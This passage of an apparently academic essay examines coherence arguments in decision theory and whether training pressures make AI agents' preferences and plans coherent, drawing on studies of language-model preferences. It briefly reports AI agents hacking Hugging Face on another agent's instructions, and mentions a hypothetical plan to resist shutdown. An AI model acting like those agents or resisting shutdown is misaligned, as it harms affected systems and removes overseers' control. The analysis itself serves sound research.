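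Gibbard says that whatever we decide about Zeckhauser's game, we will have to give up some strong intuition, and that we lose more by departing from the classical theory than we gain. But on his own account, such intuitions are just confident ways of weighing things, so when he and Nora disagree about separability, they disagree about how to choose. He can reject her way of choosing, but he has not shown that her plans are inconsistent, and he does not claim to have. An error theorist about reasons can accept that Nora's plan is realisable and that it differs from what Gibbard would do, but not that either of them has the better reasons.

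### Options that an agent cannot rank

People can choose between two options without ranking them, so having to choose does not make their preferences complete. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. EJT calls this a preferential gap, and it makes her preferences incomplete.

A hyperplan can represent her. It permits either option when she chooses between the egg and the album, and still permits either when a dollar is added to the egg, but it permits only the egg with the dollar when the alternative is the egg alone. This is one of the patterns among three options that contain no cycle but do not form a ranking, and it passes the test of joint realisability.

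Gustafsson argues that completeness is a requirement of rationality, using a money pump suggested by Ruth Chang. Suppose Priya owns the egg and has a dollar. A trader offers her the album in exchange for both, and since she does not prefer what she has, she may accept. The trader then offers her only the egg in exchange for the album. She does not prefer the album to the egg, so she may accept again. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the egg but not the dollar, though she could have kept both by refusing to trade. She may make both trades even if she knew about both offers in advance.

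EJT replies that nothing in Priya's preferences forces her to take this loss. She could refuse either trade without acting against a preference. So she can adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg with the dollar, the policy forbids her to take the egg alone, so she keeps the album. She doesn't mind keeping it, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

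EJT argues that the policy will never make such an agent act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because she prefers A to B, so she has to take C. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer A to C, and she would have taken A because she could foresee that both remaining options were worse.

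This policy protects Priya without ever making her act against what she prefers at the time, whereas resolute choice makes Nora do so when she refuses to empty the revolver. Priya's policy does violate separability if separability covers everything she does, because whether she takes the egg depends on what she used to have. But Gibbard distinguishes forming preferences from picking among the options they leave open. Priya can judge at every step that both options are okay, looking only at what is still available, and use her memory just to pick between them. So someone who is convinced that Nora should ignore the past could still allow Priya to use her memory in this way.

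If Priya forgets that she once had the dollar, the policy may not stop her from losing it. The policy also helps less when preferences are cyclic. The agent in the money pump that swapped A for C could use it to refuse B, because the agent prefers A to B and has already given up A. It would stop losing coins, but it would be acting against its preference for B over C. EJT's argument does not cover this agent, because the agent's strict preferences are not transitive.

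The Complete Class Theorem cannot show that an agent's preferences should be complete and transitive because, as EJT points out, it assumes that they are. The theorem says that a policy for acting on observations maximises expected utility, for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the circumstances, if and only if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. EJT adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. This matters less for the coffee drinker, who has a preference between every two cups, than for someone whose preferences have gaps. But it means that we cannot treat the money pumps as four separate arguments, each of which establishes its axiom even if the others fail.

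### Plans that come in degrees

Perhaps consistent planning yields probabilities more readily than it yields preferences. Goldstein responds to cases like Susan's by proposing that people intend things to different degrees, and that these degrees should obey the laws of probability, so Susan can strongly intend each visit but only weakly intend all 20. One of his arguments adapts the accuracy defence of probabilistic belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains that this defence does not depend on the practical consequences of bad bets. Suppose I intend to degree 0.6 to go out and to degree 0.6 to stay in. If going out is best, the ideal degrees are 1 and 0, and the squared distance from mine is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, which is also the distance if staying in is best. Degrees of 0.5 and 0.5 would be closer to the ideal in both cases,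 at 0.50. This works only if intentions ought to match the best outcome as beliefs ought to match the truth, and an error theorist would reject that assumption. Goldstein's other argument identifies degrees of intention with the strength of dispositions such as looking for means, but it assumes that contradictory commitments are irrational. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, uses Goldstein's work to explain how an expressivist can be 80 per cent sure that eating meat is wrong, by treating this confidence as a degree of planning to blame people who eat it. Like Staffel and others, he doubts that desires come in degrees of this sort, and he calls the argument about plans debatable. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, finds that the usual arguments for probabilistic belief mostly extend to moral uncertainty, but does not examine whether they work if moral judgements are not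 beliefs. Even if the arguments do work in that case, they would constrain only how strongly someone holds her plans, and Nora could satisfy them while still refusing to empty the revolver.

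## Which coherence arguments about AI still go through

A company that builds trading agents may not care whether Nora's choices about the revolver are irrational, but it may want to know whether an agent that chooses as she does will still do so after a year of training. This question is about causes, so it can have an answer even if there are no reasons. I will assume from here on that there are none.

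### The prediction without normative words

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the prediction, with an example adapted from Omohundro. An agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and it will pay $50 for a taxi to whichever city it prefers. It takes three taxis, spends $150 and ends up in Berkeley, where it started. Arbital calls such behaviour "qualitatively destructive", which sounds like a criticism, but the prediction works without it:

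1. The system has states that steer its choices as preferences or plans do, and some of these states clash.
2. In the system's environment, the clashes reduce some quantity, such as its money or its score on a task.
3. Some process changes the system when that quantity is low, and the changes tend to remove the clashes.
4. So the system will come to have fewer clashes of this kind, unless something interferes.

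None of this implies that the system ought to change. Even "clash" can be purely descriptive, meaning that the states steer the system in a circle or towards outcomes that cannot both happen.

Grace describes three ways coherent preferences could replace incoherent ones. The system might revise its own preferences, its makers might design or select a more coherent system, or it might lose out to coherent competitors. None of these requires anyone to have heard of expected utility theory. In Arbital's taxi example, the programmers only have to notice that the system is wasting money on fares.

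The competitive version can work even if no individual system changes. Suppose a firm divides its money equally between two trading programs that do equally well, except that one has circular preferences that cost it 3 per cent of its money each month. After t months, that program holds this share of the firm's money:

0.97^t / (1 + 0.97^t).

The program's share of the money falls to about 32 per cent after two years and 4.5 per cent after 100 months. But if the program meets exploitative traders so rarely that it loses only 0.01 per cent a month, it still has almost half the money after 100 months. So the prediction depends heavily on the second premise, and Carlsmith's doubt that pure money pumps are common counts against the prediction even if nobody has reasons.

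The process also responds to losses, which are not the same as violations of the axioms. Arbital illustrates this, perhaps unintentionally, with a case based on the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9 per cent chance of $5 million to a 10 per cent chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence. Suppose a switch is set to the 10 per cent chance of $1 million. A player with these preferences pays a penny to move it to the 9 per cent chance of $5 million. The organiser then rolls a ten-sided die. Unless it shows a nine, the player wins nothing under either setting. If it shows a nine, the player now has a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and so pays another penny to move the switch back.

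Training that penalised the loss of two pennies might produce either an agent that obeys independence or a resolute agent that sets the switch once and leaves it alone. So the argument better supports the prediction that advanced systems will not pay to end up back where they started than the prediction that they will maximise expected utility.

Arbital lists other exceptions. A clash that doesn't make the system worse off may survive, because removing it would take computing power. Someone might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computers and prevent it from modifying itself. And no system with limited computing power can be perfectly coherent. For example, a system might give a theorem a low probability, then give a higher one to the theorem together with a lemma, because the lemma suggests a proof, even though two claims can't be more likely to be true together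 than one of them is alone. Arbital therefore draws a weaker conclusion, that people will be unable to predict any large incoherence in a sufficiently advanced system, because the system could also find and remove whatever they could easily foresee.

### Behaviour that fits any utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that expected utility theory does not rule out any behaviour. Imagine a robot that just twitches on the ground. Write h for the whole history of the world up to some moment and a for an action, and let

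U(h, a) = 1 if the robot in fact does a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot maximises this function perfectly, and we could write a similar one for anything else. The agent in the taxis might want that tour of the Bay Area, just as people who fly to Paris and back usually want the trip and aren't being money-pumped. So if we know only that a system maximises expected utility, we can't infer that it will pursue goals in any worrying sense.

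Grace agrees that such a robot is logically possible, but replies that pressure towards coherence can matter without ruling anything out, if it makes some behaviour more likely. She also denies that a system is coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function to fit it. In her example, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. The program might prefer that exact sequence of purchases. But it might actually be driven by separate preferences for better memberships and for saving its owner's money, which it weighs differently in each comparison. In that case, if it can notice this and revise its preferences, its purchases will change.

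Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to stay put, while the other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. An observer sees two stationary cars, but the arguing couple's car will probably drive off once the argument is over.

She also guesses that such revisions will leave a creature wanting much the same things as before but wasting less in getting them, which makes it more goal-directed. For example, a creature that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated passion for riding dolphins. She does not claim to know how strong the pressure is, and humans still make the Allais choices after having hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent.

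Her reply seems right to me, but it makes the first premise much harder to check. If coherence depends on what is inside a system, we can't establish it by watching behaviour alone. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents whose goals we already know. If such an agent keeps choosing nearly as well as possible while experimenters alter its environment in many ways, they can work out from its choices what model of its environment it must have. When we know neither the agent's goal nor its model, the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. A delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic may have a strange goal, or it may have a map that labels the road as the customer's address.

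One can also try to measure goal-directedness in a way that Shah's robot would fail. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts his argument as technically sound, but points out that describing the twitching robot as a utility maximiser takes longer than describing it plainly and predicts its movements no better. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how much likelier a policy is to result from optimising a randomly chosen reward than from picking a policy at random. They generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions each, and trained a classifier to tell the two sorts of policy apart. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which optimised policies tended not to do. This shows that "goal-directed" can mean something narrower than "maximises some function", although these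 ten-state environments are much simpler than the one a trading agent would face.

Grace says in a footnote that she is unsure whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. The prediction does not depend on the answer, because it requires only that creatures do reform or that their makers reform them.

### Whether the AI plans as we do

On Gibbard's account, someone who says it would be irrational for the agent to pay for the third taxi is expressing a plan for being in the agent's position. She can't infer from this alone what the agent will do. Similarly, a chess player who thinks her opponent ought to castle can't conclude that he will unless she also believes he plans as she does. People rely on that extra premise all the time when they predict one another, and it usually works because they are predicting other people. We can't assume it of an AI system,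 and nothing in expressivism supports it.

Bratman's account of planning partly supports coherence arguments about AI. If two of a system's plans settle the same question differently, we can expect trouble, such as a half-finished job or two bookings for the same evening. But we can't infer from this that the system will resolve the conflict.

Worsnip's account seems to go further, because it implies that an AI system that really intends two incompatible things is disposed to give one up when it is fully aware of both. Someone could test this prediction on a language model, for which the nearest thing to full awareness is probably having both intentions written in the text it is processing.

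But suppose the system reads both statements, agrees that they clash and carries on with both. Worsnip can protect his account by saying that the system never had the intentions, but that wouldn't help a company forecast what the system will do. The company would first have to know whether the system had intentions in Worsnip's sense, and the obvious way to find out is to see whether it gives one up.

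So the functional and dispositional accounts supply the missing premise only for systems we already have grounds to describe as planners. For those systems, the accounts support the prediction that plainly contradictory plans won't last long. They give much less support to predictions about cyclic preferences, and almost none to predictions about independence or completeness.

### How consistent the answers are

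Most of the evidence about current AI systems concerns preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They made each model choose between pairs of outcomes, repeated the questions with the order reversed, and combined the answers. They then looked for cycles among random sets of three outcomes. The more capable models had fewer cycles, and in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. A model that tossed a coin for every pair would have a cycle in one set out of four, because two of the eight patterns of choice among three options are cycles.

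They also tested whether a single scale of value could account for each model's answers. Their statistical model treats the value of an outcome as varying from one occasion to the next, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a language model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns the standardised gap between two averages into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. This scheme fitted the answers of larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

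The low rate of cycles is impressive, because nobody asked the models to keep their answers consistent across separate questions. But the method hides some kinds of disorder. If a model always picks whichever outcome comes first, combining its answers from both orders makes it look exactly indifferent. Since the models had to pick one outcome, they also could not report that they had no preference. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively the models answered, and acknowledge that a decisive model might still be ranking outcomes at random.

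*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats position as a problem in its own right. When a language model has to answer with a single token, such as "A" or "B", it gives each label a score v and picks label i with probability

P(i) = exp(v_i) / Σ_j exp(v_j).

Under the softmax formula, a model that scores saving at 2 and spending at 1 will choose saving about 73 per cent of the time. Economists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how much people value things, but the model's scores are not necessarily utilities. The formula describes how the model produces an answer, and it would fit just as well if the model responded only to the letter A. Shah's objection applies here, because the scores measure how much the model values saving only if saving keeps its score when it moves from A to B and when a third option is added. The study found that coherence about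 economic matters was clearly distinct from indifference to irrelevant features such as position. Models that were sensitive to position also tended to be sensitive to which other options were offered.

We also need to know whether models' stated preferences affect their behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that researchers should test the link between utilities and behaviour instead of assuming it. It cites Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites another 2026 study, which compared what models say they prefer with what they choose and found only moderate coherence. It also criticises an earlier experiment for using a hypothetical choice to test revealed preference, because the model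 had no reason to think its choice was real.

Even consistent answers would not show that a model plans. A restaurant guide can rank 500 restaurants without any cycles, but its ranking is not a plan to eat at any of them. To work as a planning state, a ranking would have to settle what the system does next. Mazeika and colleagues asked about states of the world that the models mostly could not bring about. They also asked each question separately, so a model that gave conflicting answers to two of them was like the traveller who has forgotten one of her plans. To test for Worsnip's disposition, researchers would have to show the model both answers and see whether it changed one.

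The decline in preference cycles also doesn't show that the money-pump argument explains it. No one has shown that these models faced trades during training that exploited their cycles. A model that understands the outcomes better may just give more consistent answers about them. If so, consistency comes with capability and doesn't depend on whether conflicting preferences lead to losses.

### Plans inside the models

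In 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic found something closer to a plan inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, an internal representation of "rabbit" was already active, and the line it wrote ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line ending in "green".

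This is good evidence, obtained without asking the model what it prefers, that a state formed early can control several later steps. But representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began, and nothing went wrong. In that respect they were more like Timna's competing desires to study and to see a film than like two plans. Perhaps one of them became a plan when the model started writing towards it, but that plan had to last for only one line of verse.

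AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than before. According to measurements Levine cites, by May 2026 an AI system could succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. It is hard to see how a system could do such work without something that functions as a plan, even if the plan is only a list in a text file. When hundreds of AI agents hacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026, they were pursuing a goal that another agent had given them. Investigators could read transcripts in which the agents reasoned about how to achieve it.

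So the first premise looks fairly secure for some current agents, at least if Bratman's account of what plans do is the right test. It doesn't follow that their plans are becoming more coherent. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper, looked at how models fail. It divided their errors into a part that is the same on every attempt (bias) and a part that changes from one attempt to the next (variance), and defined incoherence as

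incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 10, so all its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. The first model looks as if it consistently pursues the wrong goal, while the second looks as if it has no stable goal.

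In the paper's experiments, models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied, and in several experiments larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. This is compatible with the decline in cycles, because a model could rank 500 outcomes almost perfectly and still fail at a long task in a different way on each attempt. A model could also fail in the same way every time because it has two plans that clash, and it would then score as perfectly coherent on this measure. But the finding counts against the assumption that whatever makes models more capable will also make their long-term conduct more orderly.

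None of these studies directly tests the third premise, that some process removes clashes because they hurt the agent's performance. Developers do train models against numerical scores, and Levine notes that reinforcement learning builds an explicit objective into training this way. He adds that a trained system often does not adopt that objective as its own, especially in circumstances unlike those of its training. A better test would give an agent a long task with two commitments it cannot both keep, and vary how much the clash hurts its performance. If the agent drops one commitment sooner when the clash hurts performance more, and further training makes it quicker to do so, then the process that the prediction depends on is present.

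### Advice to a machine

An error theorist rejects the advice to be coherent if it means that every agent has a reason to be coherent. An expressivist who accepts Gibbard's account can still give the advice, but she is expressing her own plan to stay in Berkeley if she were the agent in the taxis. If the agent plans to keep travelling, the two disagree about what to do, but neither has made a factual mistake.

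She can point out that the third taxi will take the agent back to the start, but if the agent already knows that, she can only repeat her plan or try to change its preferences.

With a language model, it is also unclear whose position someone judging its coherence is planning for. Gibbard's plans are for the situation of a particular person at a particular time. Suppose a model picks A over B in one conversation, B over C in another and C over A in a third. The person judging it can plan for being the model in each conversation and permit all three answers. The cycle belongs to the model as a whole, but the model makes choices only within individual conversations. This is much like Shea's difficulty about Ann and Bob, where we have a plan for being each of them but no plan for being both at once.

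### Coherence as a specification

The developer does face a choice about all three conversations at once, because she can retrain the model. She might specify that fewer than 1 per cent of triples form a cycle, whatever order the options come in. She can then test the model and refuse to release it if it fails. A developer who is an error theorist can do all of this, since she only has to want a model that meets the condition, perhaps because she will be paying for the taxis. But she cannot tell a colleague who wants something else that he has a reason to adopt her specification.

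An expressivist developer needs to distinguish her plan for what to build from her plan for what to do if she were the system. She might plan to resist being switched off if she were a system with strong preferences about the future, and still plan to build a system that lets her switch it off. These plans are for different situations, so a single hyperplan can contain both. So even if expressivism is true, the argument that developers should build coherent systems because incoherence would be irrational *for the system* is missing a step.

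Coherence may also be the wrong thing to specify. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but whose AI then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be perfectly coherent if it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The problem is that its valuations don't match its owner's, and together they have spent money she would rather have kept. A developer who wants to prevent this has to specify whose valuations the system should follow. Mazeika and colleagues altered a model's utilities to match those of a citizens' assembly. They report that this reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios.

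There is some evidence that developers can build to a specification of this kind and check the result. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes training an open-source model to have a chosen utility function, at two levels of risk aversion. The method used to estimate preferences then accurately recovered both levels from choices outside the training data. The test was narrow, but it did not require deciding which level of risk aversion is rational.

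The prediction still limits what a developer can specify. Arbital allows that someone might deliberately build an incoherent system for safety, but warns that the design would have to withstand training and any changes the system made to itself. It also advises against relying on advanced systems to be coherent without some further safeguard. A developer who wants a system with preferential gaps can be a little more hopeful, since EJT's policy suggests that a system can have such gaps without losing anything by them. But a system that follows the policy has to remember what it has turned down, and if the developer limits its memory to save money, further training for profit may remove the gaps.
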